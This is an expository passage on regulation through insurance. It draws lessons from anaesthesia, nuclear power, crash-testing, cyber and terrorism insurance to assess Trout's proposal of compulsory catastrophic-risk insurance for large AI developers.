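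Anaesthesia is the most encouraging example. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment also improved over this period, so pricing does not explain the whole decline. Doctors anaesthetise millions of people, so even an accident rate of one in 10,000 produces a steady supply of claims, but a catastrophe with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year may leave no claims to study.

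Nuclear power is a closer parallel for insuring against rare catastrophes. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer gave discounts to those that did well. Serious incidents later declined sharply, and insurers kept more of the risk themselves. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of those rules from that of the discounts. Trout and colleagues report that insurers had priced the risk fairly accurately by the 1970s despite having little data. American law also makes every operator contribute if an accident at one plant exhausts that plant's own cover, so each has a stake in the others' safety. Trout recommends a similar compulsory scheme for AI, in which a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covers a few large developers for catastrophic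 risks only. He would not let developers meet the requirement through an insurer they own outright.

Car insurers changed safety mainly by publishing information. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and rates them. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 per cent lower in 2010–2016 models than in 1995–1999 models, and much of the drop came from manufacturers redesigning cars to improve their ratings. Crash tests show buyers how a car performs in a rare event before they choose, so they can respond without waiting for an accident or knowing how likely one is.

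Cyber insurance has a weaker record. Insurers have long relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often answer wrongly, and policies still differ on what counts as a cyber event. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance also accuse insurers of underpricing risk to win business, and of helping customers avoid liability by box-ticking or hiding information. Kenneally claims that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents, so underwriters who use these methods for AI may be checking the wrong things.

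Insurers can also misprice the risk of a catastrophe, charging almost nothing for it beforehand and refusing to cover it afterwards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the market for terrorism insurance collapsed. Lenders and aircraft owners insist on cover, so construction projects stalled and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. If insurers withdrew in a similar way after an AI disaster, safe systems would lose cover along with dangerous ones, unless insurers had already learned to tell them apart.
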